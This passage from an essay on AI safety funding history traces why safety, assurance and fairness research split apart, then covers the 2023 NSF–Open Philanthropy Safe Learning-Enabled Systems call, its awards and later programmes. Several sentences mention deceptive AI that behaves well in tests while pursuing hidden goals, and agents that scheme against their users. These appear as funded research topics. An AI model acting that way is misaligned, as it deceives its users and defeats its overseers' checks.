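The same difference appears in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's map of the literature. Safety papers on distribution shift mostly address loss of performance, while ethics papers on it often address loss of fairness. The techniques overlap much more than the aims. The 2015 Stanford project and the later Illinois project on speech recognition both sought good worst-case performance, Stanford under the worst set of conditions and Illinois for the worst-served group of people.

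### Why researchers separated

The funders' own rules are the simplest explanation. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute expected good candidates for its grants to be poor candidates for NSF or DARPA funding, and Open Philanthropy looked for neglected problems. Such rules could separate two sets of grantees even if relations between them were good. But Russell, Dietterich and Veloso all received both government and philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy also funded Russell's centre before knowing whether NSF would, which it probably would not have done if its main concern had been avoiding overlap. DARPA and NSF had no comparable rule separating them from each other, yet they wrote very different calls for proposals.

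Each funder's intended users explain the calls much better. DARPA served people who operate machines, NSF and Amazon's programme served people whom machines judge, and Open Philanthropy wanted results for people who build and check AI systems. Each remedy in the table suits its funder's intended users. This also explains why the Lloyd's Register Foundation used language like DARPA's. But the intended users explain what researchers built better than whom they worked with. A heatmap of an X-ray could help a radiologist, a patient and a programmer looking for a fault, and one team could have studied all three uses.

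Personal networks account for more of the collaboration. Open Philanthropy, DARPA and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund all relied on contacts to some degree, and the safety community that Ahmed observed depended on reputation. Open calls brought in different people, as we would expect if networks mattered. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition reached established researchers such as Veloso, and Open Philanthropy's 2021 call reached Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Networks still had some influence in those calls, since eight of the 37 projects of 2015 came from people in the effective altruism movement. But some professors took Future Fund money without asking about its purpose, which suggests that a large enough grant could recruit people from outside the network.

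Funders also differed in what they counted as success, which probably kept some researchers from applying. DARPA wanted teams to meet milestones, Open Philanthropy would back a long shot like MIRI, and NSF's fairness programme required advances in computing. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024), based on 75 interviews with people including researchers, developers and activists, argues that ethics work gained legitimacy when it used numbers and automation, but not when it was based on people's own experience of harm. A programme that pays for measurable fairness therefore divides ethics researchers from one another as well as from everyone else.

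Methods have a similar effect. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), safety and ethics experts discussed research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews and experiments. They disagreed about how well it fits the field, largely because they had incompatible ideas about evidence and some did not know the methods well. But the obstacles they felt most were shortages of time, money and participants. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which paid for large user studies, suggests that money mattered. Roytburg and Miller's terms would label most of that work as safety, so safety research did include human subjects when a funder required it.

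Publishing in different places may also have kept the communities apart. Fairness researchers had their own conference, while safety researchers often published on forums and their own organisations' websites. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this as an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, where researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

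Venues could also be hostile to particular kinds of work. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue that included Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that papers about the power of the AI industry had trouble getting published. Some earlier reviewers had in effect advised the writers not to mention power at all.

Separate venues probably reinforced a split that already existed. The main ethics conferences started in 2018, after the funders had already written quite different funding calls. Of the 6,442 papers that Roytburg and Miller studied, 4,981 (77%) came from the nine general conferences, where both sides published. Sharing these venues was evidently not enough to make the two sides collaborate, although a conference with thousands of papers gives strangers little reason to meet.

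The last explanation is politics and moral outlook. Roytburg and Miller write that ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people whom AI already harms, while engineers complain that calls for justice are often too general to build into software. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movements from which much of AI safety came and now works on AI ethics, told Hendrix that AI safety grew directly out of a set of utopian ideologies.

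In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the belief that general AI is coming attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. She gives no figures, but spending by the best-known programmes is consistent with her claim. Open Philanthropy had spent more than $110 million on AI risk by March 2019, while the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and the entire NSF and Amazon programme together came to about $46 million. This comparison excludes fairness research that NSF and others funded elsewhere.

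Moral outlook affected what the funders supported. Holden Karnofsky's case for making AI a priority rested on catastrophes that future systems might cause, and someone who gave more weight to present injustice would have spent the money differently. Open hostility explains the separation less well because it came later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place the growth of the tensions in the past few years, and Ahmed's team thought the safety community was still fairly small in 2022. By then the funders had been writing different calls for proposals for seven years. A quarrel over the distant future also cannot explain why DARPA and NSF funded such different work, since neither agency based its programmes on that concern.

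### More than two camps

The usual account of two camps combines two divisions that do not coincide, one between safety and ethics and the other between philanthropic and public money. Dietterich's research would count as safety whether the Future of Life Institute or DARPA paid for it, and fairness research had both private and public funders. DARPA's engineers did not fit well in either camp. They wanted evidence that would satisfy a certifier and seldom discussed superintelligence or social justice. Many of them published in venues that the bibliometric studies did not cover.

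The number of camps also depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on TaxiNet and on bail software would both qualify, as would nearly everything funded in this period. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this appealing view conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. If they are right, much of the divide is about which researchers call their work AI safety.

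The field is better described as at least three overlapping communities, working on advanced AI, the assurance of machines and fairness, with security research touching all of them. The most likely explanation for their separation is that funders started with different harms in mind, which gave them different users and different tests of success. Networks then determined who heard about the money and felt able to apply. Conferences and public arguments later made the boundaries harder to cross. The evidence that funders started from different harms is fairly good because their calls for proposals record what they wanted. The evidence about networks comes mainly from the safety community, so it may not hold equally for the others.

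Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of industrial, philanthropic and state funding among their open questions. Researchers could study it with existing records, since many papers name their funders in the acknowledgements. They could label authors by funder, include the formal methods conferences, start in 2015 and repeat the count of co-authorship links. If authors with Open Philanthropy grants and authors with DARPA contracts rarely wrote together, even when they worked on the same problem, the source of funding would matter more than the evidence so far suggests.

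## The first joint call by NSF and Open Philanthropy, 2023

On 27 February 2023 NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It was the first joint call by NSF and Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. If the two funders' researchers had been separate mainly because the calls were separate, a joint call should have drawn applicants from both groups.

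### The negotiation and the money

The call appeared three months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI safety had become a public subject. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post announcing the call to alignment researchers, mentions "a year of negotiation", so the talks had begun before the release, around early 2022, when Open Philanthropy was choosing the winners of its own open call.

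Donors close to effective altruism had plenty of money at the time. In *How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least four groups were funding AI safety research and that all struggled to find enough good applicants. The contributor was pessimistic about the quality of any grants NSF might make. But a shortage of applicants is also a reason to work with NSF, because it reaches professors who have never heard of Open Philanthropy and its awards count towards a university career.

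NSF and Open Philanthropy planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $5 million to NSF for the programme. The call also names Good Ventures, but Good Ventures usually pays for the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, so it probably didn't contribute separately. If so, NSF paid $15 million, or three-quarters of the total. Open Philanthropy also records a grant of $309,441 to the National Academies, which advise the federal government, for research on machine learning in "safety-critical environments".

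NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) states that NSF would run the peer review and make every decision on which projects to fund. Staff of the two foundations could observe the review and read the proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews, but they had no vote and could not take part in any proposal. Amazon had no such access in the fairness programme but kept control of its own payments, whereas Open Philanthropy gave its money to NSF and received copies of the project reports.

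Applicants only had to satisfy NSF's reviewers and did not have to share Open Philanthropy's worries about power-seeking AI. This was a large concession for a foundation that normally relied on its own officers and advisers.

### What a proposal had to show

NSF wanted evidence of *end-to-end* safety, meaning the safety of the whole system in its surroundings. It argued that the usual method, scoring a program on a fixed set of test cases, gives little assurance of safety in unprecedented conditions.

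At the same error rate, TaxiNet's mistakes can be more dangerous if they come together than if they are scattered. Suppose it takes 20 pictures a second and badly misjudges the aircraft's position in 1% of them, which is 40 of the 4,000 pictures it takes in 200 seconds of taxiing. If the 40 bad estimates are scattered, each one steers the aircraft wrongly for a twentieth of a second before the next picture corrects it. If they all come together at a runway crossing, the aircraft steers wrongly for two seconds and travels 20 metres in that time at 10 metres per second.

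Every proposal needed four separate sections, and NSF would return without review any that left one out. For TaxiNet they might read as follows.

- *Components*: a neural network estimates the aircraft's position, because no handwritten program copes well enough with camera images.
- *Rationale*: in plain English, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway, and this matters because it could hit something.
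- *Safety plan*: the property holds in daylight on a dry surface with working brakes, and a software tool measures how far the system has it.
- *Validation*: the team tests the claim in a simulator, then on a small aircraft.

Teams could request up to $800,000 over three years for a "foundation" project, or up to $1.5 million over four years for a "synergy" project, which had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF accepted that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible, and allowed teams to rely on systematic tests under realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions instead of a mathematical proof.

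Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division that had earlier run the fairness programme, told Federal News Network that the aim was to apply safety principles from bridges and aircraft to software. He wanted software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. He illustrated the danger of bad data with an example from fairness, saying that a face recognition program trained on 120 faces with an even range of skin tones does much better than one trained on 10,000 white faces.

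### Whose words they were

A month before the call, Ellis and colleagues still described AI safety as a separate subfield of AI, and cited the Future of Life Institute and MIRI as evidence of its importance. They thought its methods would not be enough to assure the safety of an autonomous vehicle, but could help if engineers used them during training. The NSF call used the terms of both AI safety and safety assurance.

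| Wording in the call | Tradition | Closest earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| "learning-enabled" systems and components | Assurance | DARPA's Assured Autonomy |
| "environmental assumptions" under which a system is safe | Assurance | DARPA's conditional evidence |
| "rigorous evidence" that a system meets "precise safety specifications" | Assurance | Formal methods and certification |
| monitoring "during deployment" | Mostly assurance | DARPA's continual assurance; NSF's letter of 2015 |
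| "unknown unknowns" | Both | Thomas Dietterich's 2015 project for the Future of Life Institute |
| "reverse-engineering" the "internal logic of learned models" | Alignment | Interpretability in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call |
| "competently achieving unintended objectives" | Alignment | Competent misgeneralisation in the same call |

The matches are close, though they don't prove that anyone copied the wording. The phrases from alignment mostly describe what can go wrong, while those from assurance mostly describe what a researcher has to deliver. For example, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a silent failure, alongside reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions. But a researcher worried about unintended objectives still had to state a precise property, list the conditions under which it holds and measure it. This is straightforward for an aircraft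 on a taxiway but much harder for a system that might behave well in every test while pursuing another goal, because nobody knows how to write "has no hidden goal" as a testable property. NSF's description of the programme does not use the word "alignment" or mention systems that seek power.

NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers, although the Future of Life Institute had made security one of its four headings in 2015. It also excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by improving its ordinary performance, such as its accuracy on standard tasks.

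Alignment researchers read the second exclusion in different ways. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* names transparency and anomaly detection as welcome topics and describes the exclusion as a ban on research that speeds up AI capabilities. A reader of the post replied that the exclusion was narrower, ruling out safety gains that come merely from making a system less incompetent by standard measures. On that reading, it would still allow a project that improved a model's awareness of its own situation or produced tools more useful to developers than to safety researchers. The reader's interpretation fits NSF's wording better, because the exclusion concerns how a project makes systems safer, not what else its results could be used for.

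### The first awards

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023. Eleven projects shared $10.9 million, or about $990,000 each on average, compared with about $730,000 in the last round of the fairness programme. NSF had expected to make nine awards.

According to NSF's published descriptions, seven of the projects concerned robots, vehicles and power grids. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley studied power systems under distribution shift. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to find rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to handle them. Researchers at Princeton planned a system that would monitor a robot's actions and intervene when necessary. A team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina called its system "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older design in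 which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one misbehaves. Collins had used much the same idea for its taxiing aircraft.

Two projects developed general methods. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, aimed to detect data unlike a system's training data. The other, by the University of Michigan, Arizona State University and Ohio State University, used *distributional* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. Suppose that a delivery robot earns 8 points every time it takes a back street. On the main road it earns 10 points on 99 trips out of 100, but loses 100 points in a crash on the other. The main road averages

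0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9,

so a system that compares averages will choose it. A system that also knows about the 1% of crashes can be told to avoid them.

The other two projects dealt with generative AI. A Harvard team proposed methods with theoretical guarantees that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The project's title, "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term", is the only one of the eleven to mention the long term. A team at UCLA and Illinois planned to verify and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate text or actions one step at a time, partly to align them with human values.

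The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) won an award at each of the two levels. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the smaller one, led by Nikolai Matni with George Pappas. Matni and Pappas used "end-to-end" in their own sense, to cover a system's life from design to use. During design, they would train a four-legged robot for the difficulties they could predict, or "known unknowns", for instance by varying its surroundings or training it against the worst conditions they expected. In use, the robot would detect situations outside its training, then balance staying safe against collecting data for the next round of design.

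Matni and Pappas also wanted a theory of which data matter for safety. A robot learns more about slipping from one step on an oily patch than from hours of walking on flat ground. Matni told Mallon that he was "okay with losing a few robots" if the method eventually succeeded. The approach suits machines whose failures are cheap and easy to see, so it does not suit the deceptive systems in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

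### Who had paid the winners before

The recipients whose earlier funding is easiest to trace had government money. *Robust Learning for Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis, 2024) presents a project on robots that steer by camera, funded by NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). The award's number indicates a proposal from about 2020. Penn and Berkeley, which between them took part in three of the first eleven projects, had both worked on DARPA's Assured Autonomy, though the same people may not have been involved.

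Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech, a second-round winner with a similar history, received a young researcher's award from NSF in 2018 and another from the Army in 2019, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for his work under the joint programme. The work would help a drone, for example, stay on course in strong wind without waiting for a person. The Army Research Office was paying him $480,000 to study decisions in battle against an opponent who tries to disrupt the machine, the kind of problem NSF had ruled out.

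Evidence that the joint programme's investigators had earlier philanthropic funding is much harder to find. Open Philanthropy lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Chelsea Finn, Dan Klein and Colin Raffel among the winners of its own call, but none of them attended the 2025 workshop for the joint programme's investigators. The comparison is rough, since a few winners may have missed the meeting and not everyone there had a grant. But the programme does not seem to have attracted many of the people Open Philanthropy was already funding.

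### The second round and the workshop

NSF held the second and last round in 2024. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, according to *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024). A George Mason University project on self-driving cars would examine the cars' software from the inside to find and repair faults that show up in near-collisions, according to CPS-VO. The project runs from October 2024 to September 2027, so some of the programme's results are not yet available.

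The investigators met at Penn on 26 February 2025. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that most of them came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organisers therefore had to invite specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing from outside the programme. The investigators' backgrounds are the best evidence of the joint call's effect. The call used philanthropic money and some of the philanthropists' vocabulary, but most of the researchers it funded came from assurance research.

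The required sections are one likely reason, since control engineers routinely write specifications and validation plans. Another is that these engineers already knew how to apply to NSF, while many alignment researchers worked in companies or small non-profits and had private funders with shorter forms. A list of unsuccessful applicants would help to separate the two explanations, but NSF keeps that information confidential.

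The workshop brought together people who seldom met. One of the three invited speakers was Aaron Roth, who had held a grant from the fairness programme and spoke about measuring the uncertainty of predictions. The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. They sorted the definitions they had heard into three kinds: safety of the system's physical state (such as a quadcopter that never hits the ceiling), safety against adversaries, and safety as the people around a system experience it. Under the third kind, they suggested that a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe. One of their four working groups covered attacks and defences, which the call had excluded.

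*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* calls for closer collaboration among researchers in formal methods, machine-learning theory, foundation models and human-AI interaction. It cites a 2024 paper on "guaranteed safe AI" that Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark wrote with verification specialists, including Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia. That group brought alignment and assurance together more fully than most of the programme's projects did.

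### Joint programmes in 2025 and 2026

NSF's web page for the programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now archived, and the original call covered only two rounds. In 2025 Open Philanthropy went back to choosing projects itself, with a call about twice the size of the whole joint programme. TDAI (2025), an institute at Ohio State University, reported that Huan Sun had received two Open Philanthropy grants, one to study computer-operating AI agents that depart from what the user wanted even when nobody is trying to mislead the agents.

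The clearest successor to the joint call is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, the public funder UKRI, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic. The project announced another £12 million when it named its first 60 grants, bringing the total to £27 million. The institute used the word "alignment", which NSF had left out, and defined alignment research as work on AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. It also accepted money from companies that build AI, which raises the question Yochai Benkler put to NSF about Amazon. Other funding stayed private. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies,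 lists 11 recipients of just over $5 million, including Apollo Research for work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users.
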